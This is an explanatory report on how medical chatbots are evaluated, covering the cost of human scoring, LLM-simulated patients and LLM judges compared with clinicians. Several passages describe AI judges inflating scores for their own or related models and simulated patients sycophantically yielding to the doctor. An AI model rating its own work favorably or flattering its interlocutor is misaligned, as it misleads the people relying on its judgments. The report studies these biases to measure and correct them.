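| Specialists' scoring in the 2025 AMIE study (30,528 judgments) | 20 seconds per judgment | 170 |

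The last row suggests that a study of AMIE's size does not take an especially large number of hours to score. Even if each specialist spent five minutes reading each consultation, scoring would take about 250 hours. Finding 33 specialists in the right fields and scheduling 318 live consultations around the availability of actors and doctors is probably harder.

Medical schools keep the cost per person down by testing many students at once. *Assessment formats in dental medicine* lists estimates from $15 to $200 per examinee for an OSCE, though most of these are old. A chatbot study would probably cost far more per candidate, because the expense of writing cases and training actors is spread over only a few models. Laboratories could lower the cost by sharing cases, actors and sessions, so that several chatbots take the same exam.

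Teams can also save money by scoring some conversations in less detail than others. One rater could score every conversation on a short list of safety criteria, while three raters apply the full rubric to a random sample. An AI judge could apply the full rubric to the rest, if the team uses the human scores to correct for its errors. The sample has to be random because raters who choose the conversations will probably pick the most striking ones.

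### Models that change before the results appear

*Nature Medicine* received the CRAFT-MD article in August 2023 and accepted it nearly 14 months later, in October 2024. By the time the article appeared in 2025, newer models had overtaken the ones it tested, which included GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2. Human studies have the same delay and also need time to recruit people. Releasing a preprint makes the results available sooner but does not shorten the study.

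An old result still has value when a new model comes out. For example, the AMIE pilot's findings about doctors' history-taking by text and by voice still hold. But nobody can assume that the new model is at least as safe as the old one. In *AIPatient Arena*, the newer Claude model was worse than the older one at following up unclear answers.

The second study should be cheaper than the first because the team can reuse the cases, rubric and rater training. The team could test each new version on 50 of the original cases and repeat the full study once a year. It should mix some old conversations with the new ones, without telling the raters which are which, to check whether the raters have become stricter or more lenient. It should also avoid retesting only the cases that the old version failed, because results vary from run to run and even an unchanged chatbot would pass some of them the second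 time.

A team that reuses cases needs to keep them private, because a model trained on them could score well from memory. The team could publish a few cases as examples and replace some of the others each year.

### Whether human evaluations can be large

Fajardo and colleagues argue that human-in-the-loop evaluations are hard to reuse at scale because they cover few cases with coarse rubrics. The study they criticize, CRAFT-MD, is a poor example because it used 2,000 cases and had language models play the patients. Fajardo and colleagues mistakenly describe it as having dermatology residents consult with the models.

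The evaluation program at Hippocratic AI, a company whose voice agents telephone patients, is a better test of their argument. *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, the company's 2025 paper on the program, reports that 6,234 licensed US clinicians tested four versions of the system in more than 307,000 calls. An announcement by the company's chief medical officer gives the exact number as 307,038 (Bhimani, 2025). That is nearly a thousand times as many as the 318 consultations in the first AMIE study.

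The company managed this by spreading the calls across many clinicians, who made about 49 each on average. If a call and its feedback took ten minutes, this would be about one day's work per clinician, or 51,000 hours in total. A company can therefore have people test a chatbot on a very large scale if it is willing to pay for it.

The program scored far fewer aspects of each call than MedPI did. *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage review in which the clinician on the call flagged anything that seemed unsafe, nurses at the company checked the flagged concerns and decided how serious they were, and physicians settled the complex ones. The main results place advice in one of five categories: correct, incorrect but harmless, or carrying a risk of minor harm, of severe harm, or of death.

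These categories can show that one version gives dangerous advice less often than another, but not whether a mistake came from a question the system failed to ask, an answer it misheard or a fact it did not know. The company also reports separate error rates for medication, test results and the decision to involve a human. These are more useful to a developer, but they cover far fewer than 105 dimensions. Scoring all 307,000 calls on 105 dimensions, at 20 seconds per judgment, would take about 179,000 hours.

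The tasks were also narrower than a consultation with Ruth. The system educated patients, followed up with them and handled administrative work, but it did not diagnose, and it could pass difficult calls to a person. The rate of correct advice on these calls is not comparable with diagnostic accuracy in the AMIE studies.

The company's publications do not fully agree with each other:

| | 2025 paper | Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026 |
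|---|---|---|
| Calls | More than 307,000 | 306,965 |
| Nurses | 5,969 | 6,294 |
| Physicians | 265 | 233 |
| Correct advice, first named version (Polaris 1.0) | 96.79% | 93.23% |
| Correct advice, final version tested | 99.38% | 99.58% |

These differences do not affect the conclusion that the program was enormous, but they matter for its most precise results. Mukherjee and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 99.53% to 99.63% for the final version. The 2025 paper gives 99.38%, which is outside this interval, and Mukherjee and colleagues repeat that figure for Polaris 3.0 elsewhere in their article. The interval's margin of 0.05 percentage points is of little use when two accounts of the same program differ by four times as much.

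The width of the interval suggests that the final version was tested in roughly 60,000 calls, and the company reports that it gave no advice with a risk of severe harm. If the calls were independent and the clinicians caught every such error, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 20,000. This is a much stronger result than any AMIE study could provide. But the company says it has made more than 10 million real patient calls, and at that rate 10 million calls would include 500 with such advice.

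The true rate could be higher, because the nurses and physicians reviewed only concerns that someone had already flagged. If the clinician on the call missed an error, the call counted as correct. Having other clinicians score a random sample of unflagged calls would show how often this happened. Calls by the same clinician may also resemble each other, in which case 60,000 calls provide less information than 60,000 independent tests would.

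Scores can reach a ceiling even in a program of this size. Hippocratic AI's *Safest Clinical Voice AI for Healthcare* reports that by 2026 the company had carried out more than 775,000 test calls with over 7,700 clinicians. It rates 99.90% of Polaris 6.0's advice as correct and the other 0.10% as incorrect but harmless. Mukherjee and colleagues report the same percentages for Polaris 4.0. Either the newer version is no safer or the five categories can no longer show the difference, and it would be expensive to find out which by making more calls of the same kind.

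Hippocratic AI was testing its own product, and its own nurses judged which concerns were valid. Mukherjee and colleagues write that clinicians' feedback from the test calls also helps train the models that check the system's answers. This is a sensible way to make a product safer, but the system may then do better on test calls than with patients who behave differently. An independent team with new cases could check this with far fewer than 300,000 calls. If the true rate of correct advice were 95% instead of 99.9%, 1,000 calls would be enough to show the difference clearly.

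## Using a language model as the patient

Hippocratic AI paid thousands of clinicians to make its test calls. Most teams can't afford this, so many have a language model play the patient. Their results then depend on that model as well as the chatbot. If an AI patient playing Ruth mentions her jaw pain unprompted, a chatbot that would never have asked about it can still make the right diagnosis.

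### How an AI patient is built

The simplest AI patient is an ordinary language model given a case and a paragraph of instructions. For CRAFT-MD, Johri and colleagues told the model to act as a patient without medical knowledge and answer from the case in everyday language. They also told it not to invent symptoms or reveal more than it was asked for, and to limit each answer to one sentence.

Cases can come from exam questions, hospital records or earlier conversations. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of consultations with patient actors and sorted each patient's details under headings such as symptoms, medications and living conditions. Its AI patient starts with the main complaint and mentions other symptoms only when the doctor asks or when they are relevant. The second condition is risky. Ruth does not know that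 her jaw pain is related to her headache, but a language model playing her can link the two, so it may mention the jaw pain without being asked.

No case can cover every question a chatbot might ask. Suppose a chatbot asks Ruth whether her scalp hurts when she combs her hair, which is another sign of giant cell arteritis, but her case does not include this. Answering no would point the chatbot away from the right diagnosis, answering yes would invent a symptom, and "I don't know" would be strange from someone who combs her hair every day. In CRAFT-MD, the AI patient either denied such symptoms or said it had no information. Johri and colleagues acknowledge that its answers to these questions were sometimes unreliable, which may have made the chatbots look less accurate than they were. Case writers can reduce the problem by listing important symptoms that the patient does not have, as in Maria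 Lopez's scenario pack.

In a longer conversation, the AI patient also has to keep track of what it has said. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues gave the model the ten most recent messages and a summary of the patient's state, including which facts the patient had already disclosed. They updated the summary after every four doctor turns. Some AI patients also have simulated emotions. In MedPI, a separate model updates these after each reply from the chatbot.

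Kyung, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *PatientSim*, added personality to the simulated patients. They built 170 patients from real emergency department records and defined six personalities, including impatient, overanxious and distrustful. Patients also have one of three levels of language proficiency and one of two levels of recall of their medical history, which makes 36 combinations. A highly confused patient is the 37th.

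PatientSim covers only history-taking at a first visit, because its developers had no reliable way to generate results for every test a doctor might order. Each of its 170 patients has one of just five conditions, such as pneumonia or a heart attack. The hospital admitted 164 of them, according to the dataset's description by Kyung and colleagues. A chatbot that told everyone to go to hospital would almost always be right about these patients, so researchers can't use them to test whether a chatbot alarms people unnecessarily.

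### CRAFT-MD

CRAFT-MD, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, used 2,000 cases. Of these, 1,800 came from MedQA and covered 12 specialties. The other 200 were about skin disease, and dermatologists wrote half of them for the study. In each conversation, the chatbot questioned an AI patient until the chatbot gave a diagnosis or stopped asking questions. Each case ran five times, for a total of 10,000 conversations. The chatbots either chose from four possible diagnoses or named their own, which GPT-4 compared with the correct answer. For comparison, the chatbots also diagnosed the same patients from the written cases.

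| Model | Written case, four choices | Conversation, four choices | Written case, no choices | Conversation, no choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.820 | 0.627 | 0.486 | 0.264 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.657 | 0.467 | 0.375 | 0.169 |
| Mistral-v2-7b | 0.637 | 0.426 | 0.222 | 0.066 |
| LLaMA-2-7b | 0.395 | 0.319 | 0.169 | 0.066 |

These results are now history, since the models date from 2023, but the design is still worth studying because many later tests resemble it.

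Two further experiments help explain why GPT-4 did worse in conversation. With four answer choices and only the patient's opening statement, its accuracy was 0.520, and asking questions raised this to 0.627. When another model rewrote the patient's answers as a single paragraph, accuracy rose to 0.669, so about a fifth of the 19-point drop seems to have come from having the information scattered over many turns. Without answer choices, however, the rewriting made almost no difference.

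Much of the remaining drop probably reflects information that GPT-4 never obtained, though poor questioning was not always the reason. Some of the written cases included examination findings and laboratory results, which patients seldom know and which the chatbot's instructions did not tell it to ask for. The scores without answer choices are also harder to interpret, because some of the public skin cases fitted more than one diagnosis once the choices were removed.

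The conversations were also more rigid than real consultations. The chatbot could ask only one question at a time, no longer than one line, and the patient answered in one sentence. A real patient who is asked about a rash may also mention a new medicine or a sick child. Chatbots might lose more or less accuracy in a freer conversation.

Dermatologists reviewed 180 of the conversations, 45 for each model. Two dermatologists independently assessed a third of these, and another settled any disagreements. The reviewers found that the AI patient gave complete and relevant answers 94.25% of the time. Incomplete answers typically came after the chatbot had asked several questions at once, despite being instructed not to. The AI patient used technical language in 13 of the 180 conversations (7.22%), although every written case contained some.

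Johri and colleagues also report that 99.995% of the AI patient's answers were accurate when the case contained the information. This would mean one wrong answer in 20,000, but 180 conversations would need more than 100 answers each to produce that many. Errors may still have been rare, but the figure is probably a misprint or the result of a calculation that the article does not explain.

All 180 conversations were about skin disease, although the test covers 12 specialties. An AI patient that can turn "vesicles" into "blisters" may be worse at describing a seizure or a dizzy spell. The dermatologists also checked only whether its answers were accurate, complete and free of jargon, not whether a real patient would talk that way.

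In their mistaken description of CRAFT-MD, Fajardo and colleagues also write that dermatology residents rated the models' communication, diagnostic accuracy and safety. Johri and colleagues describe the reviewers as dermatologists, not residents. These reviewers judged whether each chatbot had obtained the relevant history and had stopped asking questions once a single diagnosis was most likely. All the patients in CRAFT-MD were AI, so it provides no evidence about how chatbots perform when residents act as patients, as ten did in Google's video study.

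### How AI patients differ from people

Cook, Overgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Patients Using Large Language Models*, studied 60 conversations with AI patients about chronic cough or diabetes. A physician played the doctor in 48 of them and GPT-4 Turbo in the other 12. Three physicians rated every conversation, and the average for overall authenticity was 4.7 out of 6. They also noted what made the AI patients less convincing:

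| Fault | Share of 180 ratings |
|---|---|
| Wordy or used unusual vocabulary | 52% |
| Too agreeable | 31% |
| Repeated the question in the answer | 26% |
| Too easily convinced by the doctor | 19% |
| Not confused or offended by jargon or poor questions | 18% |
| Volunteered too much | 16% |

Several of these faults make the chatbot's task too easy. If the simulated patient agrees to everything, a chatbot that explains a treatment badly will seem as persuasive as one that explains it well. If the simulated patient understands all the jargon, the chatbot never has to rephrase anything.

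An AI patient may also fail to show a trait described in its case. Physicians recognized the trait in 47 of 48 ratings when GPT-4 Turbo played a patient who was worried about money, but in only 20 of 48 when it played one who wanted fewer tests and medicines. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, and the physicians who gave the ratings were the study's own investigators, who had also played the doctors.

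In the study by Saggar and colleagues, GPT-3.5 played a teenage girl who had harmed herself. When the AI doctor asked what had happened, she described what led up to it, what she had done and her regret, all in one reply. Many teenagers would need time and several careful questions before saying this much. The conversation therefore couldn't show whether the AI doctor could gain a frightened patient's trust.

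The consultants in that study also found the AI patients easier to persuade than real ones. In one case, the AI played a mother who feared that a vaccine might cause autism, and she was so easy to persuade that almost any explanation would seem to work. Saggar and colleagues suggest that the cause may be sycophancy, the tendency of language models to adopt the preferences of whoever they are talking to, in this case the doctor. The patient volunteers found the AI patients authentic in 10 of 12 ratings, while the consultants did so in 6 of 12.

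Newer models still differ from people, but not all in the same way. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer the same 1,095 questions and remarks that human actors had answered in 21 consultations about respiratory problems. The actors used 12.9 words per answer on average. GPT-4o (11.8) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (13.2) came close, but Claude Haiku 4.5 used 36.0 and Mixtral-8x7B used 89.7. A team can therefore avoid much of the wordiness by choosing a different model.

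Other differences were harder to avoid, and they can make an AI patient both too cooperative and too distressed. All ten models used fewer interjections, which include fillers and signs of hesitation, than the actors did, and their answers stayed closer in meaning to the doctor's words. A program that classifies emotions in text labeled 69% of the actors' answers neutral but about 51% of the models', which contained more fear, disgust and sadness.

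The study did not check its automatic measures against people's opinions, and the actors may have been more orderly than real patients. The doctor's lines were fixed in advance, so the next question stayed the same even if an AI patient revealed too much in one answer. The study therefore shows less about how the models' behavior changes a consultation than about how they talk.

*PSI-Bench* (2026) finds similar problems in mental health, where AI patients with depression behave differently from human ones. How closely they resemble people depends on the model's size and family and on the system built around it.

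### Attempts to make AI patients more realistic

*State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) identifies the most common problems with simulated patients as revealing too much and behaving too much alike. PatientSim addresses the second problem by giving its patients different personalities. Four clinicians held 108 conversations with these patients and rated their quality 3.89 out of 4 on average. But they had read a description of each patient's personality before rating, which makes the personality easier to recognize.

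An AI patient can also be rated highly and still reveal the wrong amount of information. *Think Like a Doctor* found that PatientSim's answers often contained enough detail for a diagnosis. Its team told the AI patients to be vaguer about their symptoms, including where they were, when they began and what made them better or worse. Talkative patients could cover the gaps with long, mostly irrelevant stories. Physicians found the vaguer patients more realistic overall, but their agreement on this comparison was only 0.06, barely better than chance, so the evidence that the change helped is weak.

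*Human or LLM as Standardized Patients?* (2025) attributes early disclosure partly to systems that interpret the doctor's question and write the answer in a single step. If these steps were separate, a program could first identify which fact the question is about and then give the model only that fact. The model playing Ruth would receive the detail about jaw pain only after the chatbot asked a question that covered it.

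Another repair is to make AI patients talk more like real ones. *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026) tested models on Chinese cases based on real consultations and found many of them too formal and lacking in personality. Its framework divides each exchange into three stages and doesn't require retraining the models. The paper reports that the answers became more natural and better matched the patient's personality and the facts of the case.

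Real patients also react to how the doctor treats them. *EmoPatient* (2026), a simulator for practicing palliative care conversations, is designed around the patient's changing emotions because most earlier simulators had given them little attention. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation* criticizes a different system, in which the patient gradually reveals more facts in response to repeated or specific questions, because the patient's openness does not depend on trust. If Ruth were simulated this way, a chatbot could be rude to her and still learn everything by asking often enough.

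Chatbots' scores can depend heavily on how well the simulated patient communicates. When *VeriSim* added communication problems to its AI patients, the diagnostic accuracy of the models it tested fell by about 15 to 22 percentage points. Meditron-70B, for example, fell from 78.4% to 62.8%. Human raters rated these patients' realism 4.05 out of 5, but the results do not show that real patients would reduce accuracy by the same amount.

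Researchers who have difficult simulated patients available don't always use them for their main results. *MoBayes* (2026) takes its patient personalities from PatientSim, including distrustful, overanxious and dazed ones. It uses the plain, cooperative personality in its main experiments and the others only in a supplementary test. Readers should check which patients a paper's main score comes from.

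It also matters who judged the patients' realism. According to *PatientHub* (2026), which brings many patient simulators together in one system, AI judges have become the practical way to measure realism. But in the study by Cook and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo gave the AI patients 5.6 out of 6 for being humanlike, while the physicians gave them 4.6. An AI judge may miss unnatural behavior because it writes in much the same way.

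### Checks to run before trusting an AI patient

A team should test its AI patients before using them to test a chatbot. A person can do this by asking questions to which the right response is already known. With Ruth's case, they might include:

| What the tester does | What Ruth should do | Fault if she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Asks her to say more about the headache | Describe it without mentioning her jaw | Reveals too much |
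| Asks whether chewing hurts | Say yes and blame a bad tooth | Withholds facts or forgets her case |
| Asks about "jaw claudication", the medical term for this pain | Ask what it means | Understands too much jargon |
| Says that the headache began yesterday | Correct this to two weeks ago | Agrees too easily |
| Asks about her medicines and her eyesight together | Answer both questions | Loses information |
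| Repeats the same conversation ten times | Give the same facts each time | Is inconsistent |

The team should then have clinicians talk with a larger sample of AI patients. For *DischargeBench*, two emergency physicians talked with 48 AI patients from 16 disease groups. They rated whether each patient's personality, education, understanding of health and memory matched its description, and whether the medical story made sense. Sampling every group avoids CRAFT-MD's problem of checking only one specialty. But even if none of the 48 conversations contained a serious fault, the true rate of such faults could be as high as about 6%.

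Difficult simulated patients need a separate score, because an overall score can hide their failures. In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians checked 32 conversations, half of them with simulated patients who were confused or remembered their history poorly. They judged 93.8% of the patients' replies realistic and found that the patient kept to the assigned personality in 87.5% of conversations (equivalent to 28 of 32). If all four failures were among the 16 difficult patients, a quarter of those patients did not keep to their assigned personality.

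An AI patient can also reveal too much over a whole consultation even when its individual replies seem realistic. To test for this, the team can include a deliberately poor chatbot whose only question is "Anything else?" If it diagnoses nearly as many patients correctly as a good chatbot does, either the AI patients reveal too much or their opening statements already contain enough information for a diagnosis. Having the poor chatbot diagnose from the opening statements alone would show which.

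The same model should play the patient throughout a study. *MoBayes* used GPT-5.4-nano for every patient so that all the systems it compared would face the same behavior. If a provider updates the model halfway through, chatbots tested later may get easier or harder patients. Researchers should also repeat some cases with a patient model from another company, because a result that changes with the patient model may not hold for people either.

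The most important check is to have people play some of the same cases. An Oxford trial, for example, compared simulated users with members of the public. AI patients should lead to the same conclusions about the chatbots as people do, even if their wording differs. Suppose chatbot A diagnoses 85% of AI patients correctly and chatbot B diagnoses 80%, but with actors the figures are 60% and 75%. If there are enough cases to rule out chance as the reason for the reversed ranking, evaluators should not use these AI patients to choose between the two chatbots. They could still use them to look for dangerous replies, and then repeat those cases with people.

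## Using a language model as the rater

People can take even longer to score conversations than to act in them, but an AI judge can score them in days and apply a long rubric to every one. Its scores are much closer to a doctor's on some questions than on others.

### From transcript to score

In the 2025 AMIE oversight study, Vedadi and colleagues used an AI judge alongside human raters. For each criterion, it worked in four steps:

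1. The judge receives the transcript and general instructions for scoring a medical conversation.
2. It receives a question about a single criterion.
3. It lists arguments for and against, and marks each as minor or major.
4. It gives a final answer based on these arguments, either yes or no or a point on a scale.

Suppose the criterion is whether the chatbot asked Ruth about pain when chewing. The chatbot asked, "Does anything else hurt?", and she mentioned her jaw. The judge could list her answer as an argument for a yes and the question's general wording as an argument against. Vedadi and colleagues instructed their judge that a general question does not count as asking about a specific warning sign, so the judge should answer no. A team that only cares whether the consultation revealed the jaw pain would need to word the criterion differently.

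A program then combines the answers. *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), for example, divides the points earned by the maximum, as HealthBench does. Some teams use several judges, usually taking the majority answer for yes-or-no questions and the average for scales. In *PatientAgentBench*, Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026) averaged the scores of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They also showed both judges the patient's full case, which the chatbot had to discover by asking. Without the case, a judge reading Ruth's consultation might not realize that she had jaw pain.

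### The Master Interview Rating Scale study

In 2025, Geathers and colleagues tested language models as raters using the 28-item Master Interview Rating Scale. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored transcripts of ten recorded OSCE interviews between students and patient actors. The team compared the models' scores with 174 scores that expert educators had agreed on.

Exact accuracy is the share of items on which the judge gives the same score as the experts. Off-by-one accuracy also counts scores that are one point too high or too low. If the experts gave a student 4 for avoiding jargon, a 4 from the judge counts toward both measures, and a 3 or a 5 counts only toward off-by-one accuracy.

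Exact accuracy was 27% to 44%, depending on the model and prompt. Off-by-one accuracy was 67% to 87%, but on a five-point scale, a judge that picked scores at random would be within one point of the experts 40% to 60% of the time. The judges were 75% to 88% accurate at separating scores of 1 or 2 from scores of 3 or more, which may be enough to find students who need help.

GPT-4o gave nearly identical scores across five runs, but consistent scores could still be wrong. The models were better at rating whether students checked that they had understood the patient than at rating whether they avoided jargon and agreed on a plan. Gemini rated pacing and nonverbal encouragement from video, since a transcript cannot show them, and agreed with the experts less than expected by chance. This may be partly because the camera often showed only one speaker at a time.

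We can't tell from the study whether the judges did worse than a doctor would have, because the experts gave only one agreed score per item. Its models also date from 2024.

### How closely AI judges match clinicians

Language models are most accurate as raters when they only have to check whether someone said something. In *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, ChatGPT, Gemini and one human rater checked which history questions a physician had asked. Agreement between the raters, corrected for chance (kappa), was 0.84 to 0.89 for these questions and lower for diagnostic reasoning, treatment plans and counseling.

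Several studies also measured how well clinicians agreed with each other. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians and a panel of three AI judges assessed 95 simulated emergency consultations. The panel agreed with each physician about as well as the physicians agreed with each other on whether the chatbot gave in to the patient's demands. But the panel never used the category "avoidance", which one physician used for five conversations and the other for ten. It also labeled more conversations as appropriate refusals than either physician did, so it may have mistaken some evasive answers for refusals.

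Judging which of two conversations is better seems to be harder for a language model. In *DischargeSim* (2025), a nurse and a physician compared pairs of conversations about care after leaving the hospital. They agreed with each other more often than the AI judge agreed with them.

PatientAgentBench provides one of the broadest comparisons of AI and clinician scores. Its chatbots talked with AI patients and could book appointments or request prescriptions. Eight clinicians each scored part of a sample of 75 conversations on six dimensions. Depending on the dimension, the average AI score was within one point of the clinicians' average in 79% to 93% of conversations, while individual clinicians were within one point of each other in 63% to 93%.

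| Question | AI judges and clinicians | Clinicians with each other | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the chatbot give in to the patient? | Kappa 0.94 and 0.96 | Kappa 0.94 | *SycoEval-EM* |
| Did it refuse appropriately? | Kappa 0.77 and 0.87 | Kappa 0.90 | *SycoEval-EM* |
| Which conversation was better? | Kappa 0.59 | Kappa 0.72 | *DischargeSim* |
| How good was the triage? | 84% within one point | 70% within one point | Vatanparvar and colleagues |
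| How helpful was the chatbot clinically? | 80% within one point | 63% within one point | Vatanparvar and colleagues |

The last two rows do not show that AI judges are better than clinicians. An average of several clinicians' scores is more stable than one clinician's score, so it is easier to match.

Scores that are within one point of each other can still differ consistently in one direction. On average, the AI judges scored clinical safety 0.95 points lower than the clinicians did, and triage 0.52 points lower. The pass mark was 3 out of 5, so a difference of this size could fail many conversations that clinicians would pass. Vatanparvar and colleagues consider this strictness desirable in a medical test because the judges are more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a problem.

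Other AI judges can be too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in HealthBench conversations and checked whether chatbots noticed that information was missing. Four AI judges approved 66% to 84% of 50 replies, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. All four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, but not all were more lenient than the other. The sample was small, and Afrasyab found that 14 of the 33 shortened conversations could still be answered safely or needed none of the missing facts.

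Vedadi and colleagues report that their AI judge mostly ranked AMIE and the two groups of clinicians in the same order as human raters did. Matching rankings are weaker evidence than agreement on individual conversations, because a judge can rank three groups correctly and still misjudge many consultations. On whether AMIE avoided giving medical advice, the judge's ratings favored AMIE more strongly than the human raters' did.

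People also find that question difficult. When three medical students labeled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations, their agreement was 80%. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model behind the judge, matched the final labels 96% of the time. But the team had based those labels on the two students who agreed most, which removed some of the difficult disagreements.

Reviews of other medical uses find a similar pattern. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks, such as extracting facts from records, and 0.64 to 0.79 on summaries and reports. On complex reasoning, AI judges agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, and disagreement among physicians limits how closely any judge can match them all.

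### Favoring related models

AMIE and its AI judge both ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash in the oversight study. This is a risk because language models tend to overrate their own work and that of related models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models score their own and each other's replies on HealthBench. After adjusting for each judge's general strictness, they found that GPT-5 inflated its own score by more than 4 points out of 100 and the smallest Gemma model by nearly 11. The Llama models showed no clear preference for themselves.

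Pombal and colleagues had no doctors' scores for these replies, so they compared each judge with the majority vote of five AI judges. But the bias also appeared on programming tasks, where a computer can check the answers. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to miss a failure in its own code as in code by unrelated models. Clear criteria therefore don't eliminate the bias. On HealthBench, it was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals, and for criteria that deduct points.

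Afrasyab also found that judges tended to favor models from their own company. Leaving out GPT-5.5's scores for its own replies changed which chatbot seemed least likely to give an overconfident answer.

In PatientAgentBench, the four highest-scoring chatbots all came from Anthropic or OpenAI, the companies that made the two judges. These chatbots scored 4.16 to 4.25 out of 5, while the best Gemini model scored 3.78. The gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored below both Gemini models. A judge from a third company, or human scores for each chatbot, would help show how much of the gap comes from judges favoring their own companies' models.

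Using several judges helps only if they are good and make different mistakes. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel reduced self-preference without removing it. *DischargeBench* added GPT-5.4 and a DeepSeek model to its original judge, but agreement with physicians did not improve. Vatanparvar and colleagues tried larger panels and found that weaker judges made the scores less accurate.

### Length, prompts and omissions

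Evidence is mixed on whether AI judges reward longer replies. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study that found this bias in general chatbots and a 2025 study that did not. A team can test whether its own judge rewards length by adding polite filler to some replies, without changing the medical content, and checking whether the scores rise.

Geathers and colleagues noticed that small changes in the wording of the judges' prompts affected the scores, even with the models set to vary as little as possible. Giving the judges examples or having them extract relevant passages first did not improve accuracy overall, and often reduced it.

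DeLucia and colleagues show that a new prompt can seem to improve a judge while only making it stricter. They asked Llama 3.3 to find HealthBench answers that left out important information. When they added examples and more detailed instructions to the prompt, it found 68% of the incomplete answers, up from 27%, but it also wrongly flagged more of the complete ones. Given one complete and one incomplete answer, it had about a 65% chance of scoring the complete one higher with either prompt, compared with 50% for guessing.

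Omissions are a serious problem because a patient can't see what a chatbot has left out. DeLucia and colleagues also tested three judges on 540 answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health, for which clinicians had recorded the omissions. The best judge scored the complete answer higher than the incomplete one only 56% of the time. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers.

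Even when a model judge and a clinician both rated an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time. In one example, a pregnant woman asked about lifting weights. The clinician said the answer lacked a warning about weights falling on her abdomen, while the judge identified missing advice on when to stop exercising and which conditions make it unsafe. A developer who followed the judge's feedback would not have added the clinician's warning.

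The study tested judges on single answers, and the judges were Llama 3.3, GPT-5 Mini and a medical model called OpenBioLLM, so stronger judges may do better on consultations. Still, the results suggest giving the judge a checklist rather than leaving it to work out what is missing. For example, a judge may overlook Ruth's jaw if it is asked whether her history is complete, but it only has to search the transcript if it is asked whether the chatbot found out about pain when chewing. The checklist needs to come from clinicians, because judges that wrote their own did no better than chance in this study.

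### Correcting many AI scores with a few human ones

A team can still use an imperfect judge if it measures the judge's errors. Suppose an AI judge scores 7,200 consultations from 0 to 1, and clinicians score 200 of them, chosen at random. The other 7,000 have only AI scores. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two:

corrected average = average AI score on the 7,000 + average of (human score − AI score) on the 200

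If the AI judge's average score is 0.72 on the 7,000 consultations, and on the 200 rated by both the judge and clinicians the judge averages 0.73 and the clinicians 0.65, the corrected average is 0.72 − 0.08 = 0.64. Even a judge that is much too lenient doesn't bias this result, as long as the 200 consultations are a random sample.

How precise the result is depends on how closely the AI and human scores rise and fall together. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 0.30, which means a variance of 0.09. The variance of the gap is then 2 × 0.09 × (1 − correlation). At a correlation of 0.8, this is 0.036, and the variance of the corrected average is:

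0.036/200 + 0.09/7,000 = 0.000193

With the 200 human scores alone, the variance would be 0.09/200 = 0.000450, or 2.33 times the variance with the correction. The correction therefore makes 200 human scores as informative as about 467 and reduces the 95% margin of error from 0.042 to 0.027.

At a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the gap is 0.126 and that of the corrected average is 0.000643. The correction adds more noise from the AI scores than it removes. With 200 human scores, the corrected average is only as precise as an average of 140 human scores alone, so the team would have done better to ignore the judge.

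A later version of the method, PPI++, prevents this by giving the AI scores a weight, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains. The formula becomes:

corrected average = average human score on the 200 + weight × (average AI score on the 7,000 − average AI score on the 200)

A weight of 1 gives the original correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. When both kinds of score have the same standard deviation, the best weight is the correlation divided by (1 + 200/7,000), so it is slightly below the correlation itself. The 200 human scores are then worth:

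| Correlation | Without weighting | Best weight | With best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 467 | 0.78 | 529 |
| 0.5 | 194 | 0.49 | 264 |
| 0.3 | 140 | 0.29 | 219 |
| 0 | 99 | 0 | 200 |

With the best weight, the result is at least as precise as the human scores alone. But the team has to estimate the weight from the 200 doubly scored consultations, and the result can be slightly less precise if such a sample is very small.

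A weak judge adds little information. In the table, 7,000 AI scores that correlate with human scores at 0.3 add as much information as 19 more human scores. Even at a correlation of 0.8, the 200 human scores combined with unlimited AI scores would be at most as informative as 556 human scores. Weak judges are a realistic concern. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's choices matched people's in only 68% of comparisons between general chatbots.

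### Why each dimension needs its own check

A correction that works for one dimension can make the scores on another less accurate. In PatientAgentBench, the AI judges scored safety 0.95 points lower than the clinicians did, but task completion 0.22 points higher. Adding 0.95 points to both would correct the safety score but leave the task completion score 1.17 points too high. The correlation between the AI judges' and clinicians' scores can also differ between dimensions, so each dimension needs its own weight.

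For this reason, *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating AI judges separately on each criterion. It cites a study in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of the eleven criteria.

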